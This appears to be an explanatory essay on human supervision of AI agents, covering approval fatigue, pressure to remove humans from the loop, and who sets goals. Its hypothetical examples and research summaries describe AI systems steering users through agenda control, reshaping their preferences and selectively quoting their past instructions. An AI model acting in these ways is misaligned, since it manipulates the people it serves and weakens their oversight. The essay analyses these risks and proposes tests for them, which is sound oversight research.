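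In practice the limit is lower than the formula suggests. If the person needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, directing it takes three minutes instead of two, and the limit drops from six agents to four. The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time, but several may need it at once. Agents are bad at signalling which request is urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them, in effect, to children who treat an unopened juice box as seriously as a bleeding finger.

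The time that agents work unattended is growing, at least at the extreme. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In January 2026 about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, while the equivalent figure three months earlier was under 25 minutes. The directing times in this table are invented:

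| Agent works unattended for | Directing it takes | Agents one person can run |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 |
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 10 seconds | 61 |

In the last row, the person has stopped reading and just tells each agent to carry on. This increases the number of agents more than any other change in the table, and it requires no improvement in the technology. When agents work unattended for longer, mistakes also have more time to grow before anyone looks. A person can safely run more agents only if the agents make fewer serious mistakes or their results become easier to check.

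### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code normally asks its user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. According to the part of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around ten sessions' experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work Claude does after one message from the user.

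According to Anthropic's own summary, reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene only when they need to. That could well be better supervision. Someone who approves 200 file edits one by one can easily miss that Claude is fixing the wrong program, which someone watching the overall direction is more likely to notice.

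But the figures are also consistent with less supervision. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, because Claude has already stopped to ask. Once she turns approvals off, she has to interrupt to stop a bad action. Interruptions would then rise even if she objected to fewer actions in total. Most turns (91%) still had no interruption, and The Decoder also considered the rise small.

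The study compares beginners with people who liked the tool enough to use it hundreds of times, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Anthropic adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting that never suited them. Among Claude's users more generally, however, longer-term users work more carefully and hand over full autonomy a little less often, according to thezvi in *AI #161 Part 1*.

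We would need to know how many harmful actions got through to choose between the two readings, and neither approvals nor interruptions measure that. The experienced users' method is probably better for work that people can undo, because it saves their attention for moments when it can change the result. It is worse for irreversible actions, because an interruption may come too late, as it would have with the false police tip. A user who requires approval only for deletions, payments and messages to strangers gets most of the benefit of both methods.

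### Why approval decays

People who still approve an agent's requests may stop reading them. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, which is enough time for many requests. If one request in 500 is harmful and reading each one properly takes a minute, someone who reads them all spends more than eight hours for each harmful one they find. If the agent improves and only one in 5,000 is harmful, that rises to about 83 hours, or two working weeks.

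Inc. Russia reports that a professor of information systems at Drexel University sees a hidden risk. After a system has worked reliably for months, employees get used to checks that rarely change anything, but their employer still expects them to step in and take responsibility when it fails.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, a sensible principal reads less as her agent improves, but she can start reading again whenever that is worthwhile. Real people find it harder to resume. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. If the machine decides faster than the person and takes more into account, the person can't check its decisions as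 they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge added that even well-motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand also lose the skill. They take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need that skill most.

Approval fatigue sets in when people have seen so many requests that they no longer pay attention to what they approve. Even someone who distrusts the machine may approve a request when tired. Rested people can still be prone to automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it.

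*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to AI agents. It argues that working with agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that people need to supervise them. In the most relevant study it cites, experienced programmers in charge of coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other research it cites, people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

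Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings showing reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weak evidence of lasting damage, because the reduction may simply reflect less effort during the task. To know whether people had lost ability, we would have to test them later without the model. Older research on automation gives a better reason to expect people to lose skills they don't practise.

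The problem could also reinforce itself. AI companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. Tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could produce more such summaries, which later overseers would check even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't claim that researchers have observed the full cycle.

They propose six groups of remedies. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of what each example would do to a person's workload:

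| Remedy | Example | Effect on the person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | She records her own decision before seeing the agent's | More time per decision |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a batch of work before asking for a review | Less time |
| Monitoring | Her employer plants known errors to see if she catches them | Slightly more time |
| Training | She regularly does the task without AI | Time away from the agents |
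| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks | More people needed |
| Role design | The overseer gains nothing from approving the work | More people needed |

Planted errors look especially useful because they would supply the figure missing from Anthropic's February study. If an employer plants 20 errors in a month and the overseer catches 14, she probably catches about 70% of real errors of the same kind. Planted errors also give her something to find. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results for other purposes.

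They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. Claude Code users do seem to adapt, but by giving up approving each action rather than by reading the requests more carefully.

A harder problem is that several remedies deliberately slow people down. If an overseer has to write down her own decision first, and this raises her time per agent from two minutes to four, she can run only three agents instead of six. Early evidence also suggests that users like tools that slow them down less. An employer who adopts these tools loses output that a competitor may keep.

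### The pressure to remove the person

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts to set the pace. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and five of them must stay at human speed because a person has to decide or check something. If an AI system does the other 95 hours of work a hundred times faster, the project takes 5.95 hours. If it does them instantly, the project still takes five. In general,

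speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)

where *h* is the share of the original work that stays at human speed and *k* is how many times faster the machine does the rest. With *h* at 5%, the whole can never run more than 20 times faster, however large *k* is.

The person did 5% of the original work but accounts for 84% of the time once the machine is a hundred times faster. Anyone who wants the project finished sooner will then try to shorten the human part. Cutting it from five hours to one raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times, which no faster model could do. Likewise, an infinitely fast Claude would shorten Anthropic's interactive sessions by only a fifth, because people account for the other 80%. Halving the waits for people would shorten the sessions by two fifths.

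Something like this already happens in software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 500,000 programmers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper described by Diario TI. Successive AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 240%, but projects by only 80% and published releases by 30%. Some steps between writing code and releasing it apparently still run at close to the old speed. The programmers chose whether to use AI, so the tools may not explain all of these increases.

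Anthropic's economists made a similar correction to their own forecast, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. They had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. They lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up.

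Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the same arithmetic to argue for optimism. He said that if people still do 10% of a job, that 10% expands to fill their day and makes them about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). This would help workers if customers want ten times as much and the last 10% still needs a person.

Meta-work, which grew to 22% of sessions at Anthropic, could shrink again because agents are learning to manage other agents. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he was wrong to expect people to design how groups of agents work together, because AI systems learned to do it themselves. His agents now also find his mistakes, such as a wrong project number in a permit application.

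Workers feel pressure to use AI more even before an employer applies it. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing about 200 employees of a technology company that didn't require them to use AI. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* describes how faster work raised expectations, and people then used more AI to meet them. Some sent a quick prompt just before each break so that the AI would keep working while they were away.

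Chess is the clearest case of a task where people no longer improve the machine's results. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were good at judging which computer's analysis to trust. Since then chess programs have improved so much that a person who overrules a leading one is almost always making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players can use programs and take days over a move, nearly all top games now end in draws.

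However, chess has an exact goal, and each game ends with a score. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programming also suits agents unusually well, because a computer can check the output and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work. Chess is therefore a good guide to what happens once a machine is better at the whole task, but not to how soon machines will reach that point in other fields.

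*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI, but made it worse when the AI was better. Presumably the weaker partner has trouble telling which of the stronger partner's answers to overrule. The teams lost most on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and tended to gain on creating something.

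These experiments predate today's agents, and they measured average performance rather than protection against rare disasters. But a manager who looks only at averages would conclude that the person should no longer be involved once the AI is better at the work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it, and those who refuse lose business to competitors who go ahead.

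The shop owner could end up in this position. If a competitor's system changes prices within seconds while hers waits for approval, she may stop requiring approval even though she thinks it is wise. The argument is strong as an account of incentives but less certain as a forecast, because the outcome depends on how often unsupervised systems fail, who bears the losses when they do, and whether competitors can agree on rules.

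### Reasons to keep a person

People's corrections have been valuable on long tasks. Anthropic compared conversations, in which users can correct Claude as they go, with tasks sent by other software. In the automated tasks, Claude's success rate fell to 50% for work that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In conversations, Anthropic estimated that the rate would stay above 50% until the work would take a person about 19 hours. People may bring different problems to conversations, so correction may not explain the whole gap. The data come from November 2025, several models ago.

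In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), McCrory said that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable on those tasks. He also thought that the value of a quick research summary depends on the user's skill in evaluating it. An employer who removes everyone with that skill will find it hard to tell whether that was a mistake.

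Human review can be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate, if the AI's errors are costly enough. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments, one of which is a $100,000 fraud that its AI system misses. A reviewer's time costs $10,000, and she wrongly blocks 200 good payments at a cost of $50 each. She adds more errors than she corrects, but if she catches the fraud, she saves $100,000 at a total cost of $20,000. Approval fatigue weakens the case for keeping her. If it cuts her chance of catching the fraud to one in ten, her expected saving is $10,000, half of what she costs, and the company would do better without her.

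The law can also keep a person involved in the work. According to thezvi, the Oklahoma Supreme Court lets people use as much AI as they like without disclosing it, but holds them fully responsible for the contents of their filings. This gives a lawyer a good reason to read a filing before submitting it. In a large company, though, the person blamed for an error may not have had the time or knowledge to prevent it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. Liability works better when it falls on whoever decides how many agents each person supervises.

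A government could go further and limit the number of agents. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Anthropic's October study mentions possible billion-dollar companies in which one founder steers swarms of agents. A ban on large swarms would relieve the competitive pressure, because a company that keeps its swarms small would no longer lose business to one with larger swarms.

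The number of agents is a poor measure of danger. One agent with access to a company's bank account can do far more harm than a thousand that each summarise a public document. A company could also get round a limit on numbers by giving the same work to fewer, faster agents. Restricting what agents may do without approval would address the harm more directly, but inspectors would find it harder to enforce than a limit on numbers, and it would still need people who read what they approve.

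## Who ends up setting the goals?

A person can read every request she approves and still have little say over her agents' goals, because the agents wrote the requests. The best evidence on who makes which decisions comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

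### What people decide and what they leave to Claude

For each session, an AI model read the transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

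Claude took about ten actions per prompt, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

These shares count every decision equally, regardless of its importance. The owner of the online shop made the main planning decision when she asked for a faster checkout page. Her system's deletion of a table would count as one execution decision, the same as the choice of a file name. Suggestions are also hard to score. If Claude proposes a plan and the user types "yes", either could reasonably get the credit, and automatic records can't show whose idea it was.

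Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python rates as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case the script gets wrong. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

Most of that gap seems to exist because experts bring different work. When Anthropic controlled for task type, task value, month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 40% over the four steps from bottom to top, compared with a raw gap of 140%. The rating also depends partly on how precisely people phrase their directions, so the study can't cleanly separate knowing a subject from giving clear instructions.

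Still, users who knew the subject better got better results. Counting only successes backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, novices' sessions succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Being a programmer mattered less: in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. This is encouraging for a person directing a much faster AI, since she can know her own business well without being able to follow the code.

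The study left out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity in which Claude works without a person in the conversation. People presumably make fewer of the decisions there, so 70% is probably too high for Claude Code as a whole.

By one estimate, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share was below 1% in February.

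"Leads" is level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At that level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 3, the AI does large parts of the work, but the person still makes the decisions and combines the parts. More than 90% of Anthropic's research work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where the AI would also identify the problem to work on, according to Mint. Epoch AI calls such ratings quite subjective.

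People could still be setting every goal at Anthropic even if Claude led all the work, because a person would have made each high-level request. But the less people add after making a request, the more the result depends on how Claude interprets it.

### How a short instruction gets its meaning

The shop owner's instruction to fix her slow checkout page was an incomplete contract. She didn't say whether the page had to look the same afterwards, whether the shop could go offline during the work, or how much she would pay for a bigger server. The system had to fill these gaps with its existing assumptions about shops and their owners. A person can set goals through brief instructions only because the fast layer supplies most of the meaning, so its assumptions become part of the goal.

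Suppose the system has learned that 95% of owners who make this request want the fastest possible page (goal A). The other 5% want the page to keep working on old phones, even if that makes it slower (goal B). This owner wants B because many of her customers are elderly. She hints at this in a remark, and the system interprets such remarks correctly 80% of the time.

Out of 1,000 owners, 50 want B and 950 want A. The system interprets 40 of the 50 correctly, but it also misinterprets 190 of the 950 as wanting B. Only 40 of the 230 owners it interprets as wanting B, or about 17%, actually do. So when the system interprets an owner's remark as a request for B, it should still treat A as what she most likely wants.

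Each further remark multiplies the odds by the same factor:

odds of B = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of independent signals for B.

| Signals for B | Probability that she wants B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 77% |

She needs three signals to pass one half. They also have to be independent, so repeating the same ambiguous remark three times won't do.

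When the system has only one remark to go on, its most accurate policy is to ignore the owner. Following the remark would be right for 80% of owners, while always choosing A would be right for 95%. A company that measured only average accuracy might be pleased with 95%, even though every owner who wanted B got A.

One signal is enough if the channel is right more than 95% of the time, as plain language often is. "Keep it working on old phones" would probably be enough. The danger is in wishes that people only hint at, or don't mention because they seem too obvious. To state such a wish, the owner would have had to know that the system was assuming something else. A faster channel would let her send three signals in the time of one, but she still wouldn't know that she needed to.

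Designers can make the system more responsive to unusual people by having it ask whenever the evidence is mixed, as it is at 17% or 46%. They can also have it consider how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly choosing A does ten times as much harm as wrongly choosing B, the system should choose B once the probability that B is right passes 1 in 11, or about 9%, so her first remark would be enough.

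### A copilot for brain signals

In a brain interface with an AI copilot, a program continuously makes this kind of inference about what the user is aiming at and helps them reach it. The best example uses a cap of electrodes instead of an implant, although its designers say a copilot could improve either. A cap picks up a much noisier signal than electrodes inside the brain, so the copilot can help more. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) described the system, and Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*.

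Three people without disabilities and a man paralysed from the waist down used the cap to steer a cursor by moving, or trying to move, particular limbs. When the paralysed man tried to move his left leg, for example, the decoder moved the cursor left. The task had nine possible targets, eight in a ring and one in the centre.

The copilot gave each target a probability based on the cursor's position and the movements decoded from the brain signals. It didn't receive the signals themselves. It then pulled the cursor towards the targets, more strongly towards the likelier ones. If the cursor had been drifting up and to the right, the target in that corner would get most of the probability, so the copilot would pull the cursor mostly towards it.

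According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the healthy participants reached targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. Lee and colleagues found in their preprint that most of the gain came at the end of each movement. Participants had needed a median of 4.74 seconds to settle on a target after first touching it, and the copilot cut this to 0.05 seconds. The time they took to first touch the target did not fall significantly. The copilot supplied precision for movements the person directed, which is how people who expect humans to keep setting the goals would want to divide the work.

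But the copilot could infer only the nine goals on its list. Someone who wanted to stop between two targets would presumably have had to work against it. The experimenters also chose the target for each trial, so the copilot had no basis for favouring one. On an ordinary computer, a copilot might learn that its user nearly always clicks "Send". If the user then wanted "Delete", they would be in the same position as the shop owner with her 5%.

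In another task, participants guided a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked crosses. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't do the task without it. The arm picked up any available block it came within an inch of, whether or not he wanted that one.

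In four of his seven attempts, the arm also had to infer from its direction of movement which block or cross he meant. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* records that this inference was wrong three times. Twice the arm failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. Each error delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds. He could see the arm go wrong and try again, but the shop owner was at lunch and couldn't do the same.

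Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University of Elche who wasn't involved in the work, wrote that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user" (Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025)). That fairly describes a task with a few visible goals, but Lee and colleagues warn that shared control in general may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier research in which more automation could outperform direct brain control, but users preferred more control.

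### Agenda control

A copilot tries to infer the user's goal. A system whose aims differ from the user's can infer her goal exactly and still steer her away from it through agenda control, which means influencing the outcome by choosing which options she sees.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of agenda control in 1978 to explain how officials who propose public budgets can get larger budgets than voters want. In the model, one side makes a proposal, and the other can only accept it or reject it and keep a known fallback.

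Suppose the shop owner's system proposes her weekly advertising budget. She wants to spend $500, and the system's target is again higher than hers, at $1,500. If she rejects the proposal, spending stays at $100. In units of $100 above or below her ideal, her target is 0, the system's is 10, and rejection leaves spending at −4.

She minds overspending as much as underspending, so she prefers anything between −4 and 4 to the fallback. The system therefore proposes 4, or $900. She is $400 away from her ideal whether she accepts or refuses, so she has no reason to refuse. In practice the system could propose $899. She gains nothing from the proposal, even though she has a full veto and the system hasn't lied to her.

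A longer list of options doesn't necessarily help. The system could offer her $900, $1,100 and $1,300 and explain the advantages of each. She would choose $900 and might feel that she had set the budget herself.

Her loss depends on the fallback:

| Rejection leaves | The system proposes | Her distance from what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| −10 or worse | 10 | 10 |
| −8 | 8 | 8 |
| −4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
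| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better fallback therefore helps her more than a stronger right to refuse. If rejection left last month's budget of $400 in place, the system could get no more than $600. Her veto weakens as she comes to depend on the system, even if her formal rights stay the same. If she forgets how to run the advertising, or dismisses the person who did, rejecting a plan will leave her worse off than it used to, and the system can propose something further from what she wants.

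She could also write her own proposal, which in this model would be "$500". That is realistic for a single number but much less so for a plan to rebuild her database. When she can't do the work herself, the system has real authority over the proposal.

Rival proposers help if their goals differ. Suppose a second system aims to cut spending to −10, and she picks whichever proposal is closer to 0. If the first offers 4, the second can win with −3, the first can answer with 2, and the proposals end up close to what she wants. A second copy of the first system doesn't help, because both copies aim for 10 and neither gains by proposing less than 4. People who ask several agents for independent plans may therefore get the same plan in different words.

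The model also gives the system an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it knows exactly what she will accept. A system that was unsure would often propose less than 4 to avoid a refusal. She can make it unsure by sometimes rejecting a proposal that is barely better than the fallback. But a system with a record of hundreds of her approvals and refusals could estimate her limit well.

The choice of what people get to see matters even when nobody has a hidden aim. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. People decide only about those 50, so whoever sets the software's priorities has much of the influence over what those people learn.

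### When the person's own wishes change

In the advertising example, the owner's wish to spend $500 never changes. Real people change their minds, often because of advice, and a system that works with her every day gives a lot of advice. It might report sales every morning and never mention how many customers came back. After a year, she may care more about sales and less about loyal customers. Her next instruction would sincerely reflect those priorities, which the system helped shape.

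This makes success hard to measure. If a company finds that its system's choices match what owners want more often each year, the system may have learned their preferences or shifted them toward what it offers.

The brain's basic goals have some protection from the cortex, because reasoning can't stop the hypothalamus from producing hunger. A shop owner who uses an AI system lacks this protection, since the system can persuade the owner to give up a goal.

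Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when a system would gain by changing people's wishes. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob hates the idea and scores it −100. But seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more of them at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, four rounds look like this:

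| Policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show theories, scored by what Bob wants at the time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Show theories, scored by what Bob wanted at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −400 |
| Leave Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will convert him whenever it has more than two rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Such a system can manipulate users without intending to, if it learns that some of them become easier to please.

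Scoring everything by a person's original wishes removes the incentive to convert Bob, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start and then encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would have come to question.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when people's wishes change. Each either led to influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing. The mathematics alone can't separate good influence from bad. The same numbers could describe a system that draws someone into conspiracy theories and one that gets them to exercise, which many people dislike until they have done it for a while.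 Most readers would approve of the second.

The examples are small and invented, so they show what certain training objectives reward, but not how often today's systems change people's minds. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of this. The shop owner's accountant has probably changed what she wants from her business, and she may be grateful. But the accountant meets her only a few times a year and doesn't adjust every sentence to what worked on her last time, as an AI system could.

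### The record of past instructions

The owner might at least compare what she wants now with what she used to want. But she may have given several hundred instructions since January and remember only a dozen, so she needs the record that the system keeps.

Suppose the system tells her in October, "You asked me in March to put speed first." She did, in a message about the checkout page, but in May she also asked it to take its time with anything affecting customers' data. Either quotation would be accurate, and the system can influence her decision by choosing which one to show her. The Greek philosopher in Wiener's example of the clever slave could have influenced his master even more easily if he had also kept his master's diary.

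Records can also change without anybody selecting from them. When a long task outgrows a model's context window, the system may have to work from a summary of earlier instructions, and later from a summary of that summary. "Don't email customers on Sundays unless their order is late" can become "Don't email customers on Sundays". The owner is unlikely to notice the change because she has also forgotten the exception. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving an instruction's meaning. The chance that the meaning survives 50 rewrites is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Nobody seems to have measured how often real systems lose the meaning of instructions this way.

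A simple remedy is a page of dated standing instructions, in her own words, that the system can read but not edit. She could read 300 words in little more than a minute, and the system could read the original each time instead of a summary. If her wishes had drifted, she could also compare them with what she wrote and dispute it.

The owner can't tell from such a page which version of herself to obey. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Even with a perfect record of both instructions, it's unclear which one should count. The owner can reduce this problem by putting an expiry date on each instruction, so that her decisions from March don't bind her in October unless she renews them.

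### A source of goals or only a veto

People who expect humans to remain the source of goals can point out that companies build these systems to serve their users. An architect makes thousands of decisions about a house, and it can still be the house the client wanted. On this view, it doesn't matter that users make only 20% of the execution decisions, or that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work, because the system's assumptions are about what people want. Those assumptions apply human wishes to decisions that a slow person could never get to. People who know their subject also get better results, which suggests that what the person brings still matters.

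The opposing position is that the person will keep only a veto. She would choose among plans she didn't write, for reasons the system gave her, relying on its account of what she said before. Her veto is real, but it can be worthless, as the advertising example shows. Users may still be recorded as making 70% of the planning decisions, because a transcript doesn't show which options Claude left out.

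Checking whether the system responds to what the owner wants can't settle this, since a system that only needs her approval responds to her wishes too. Changing the fallback can. These are the proposals that each position predicts in the advertising example:

| What she wants | Rejection leaves | If the system serves her goals | If she has only a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100 | $500 | $900 |
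| $700 | $100 | $700 | $1,300 |
| $500 | $400 | $500 | $600 |

When her ideal rises by $200, both columns rise, and the second rises by more. When only the fallback improves, a system that serves her proposes the same amount, while a system that only needs her approval has to propose an amount closer to what she wants. An AI company or an outside researcher could run this test by giving a system the same request many times with different fallbacks. They would have to tell the system that they picked the fallbacks at random, because otherwise it could reasonably treat her current spending as a clue to what she wants.

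The test would miss a system that had already changed her wishes. To detect that, researchers could ask a few hundred business owners to write down their goals, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI system, and ask all of them again a year later. If the goals of owners with the system changed much more than those of the others, and mostly towards whatever the system delivers most easily, it would be hard to call those owners the source of its goals, even if they were satisfied.
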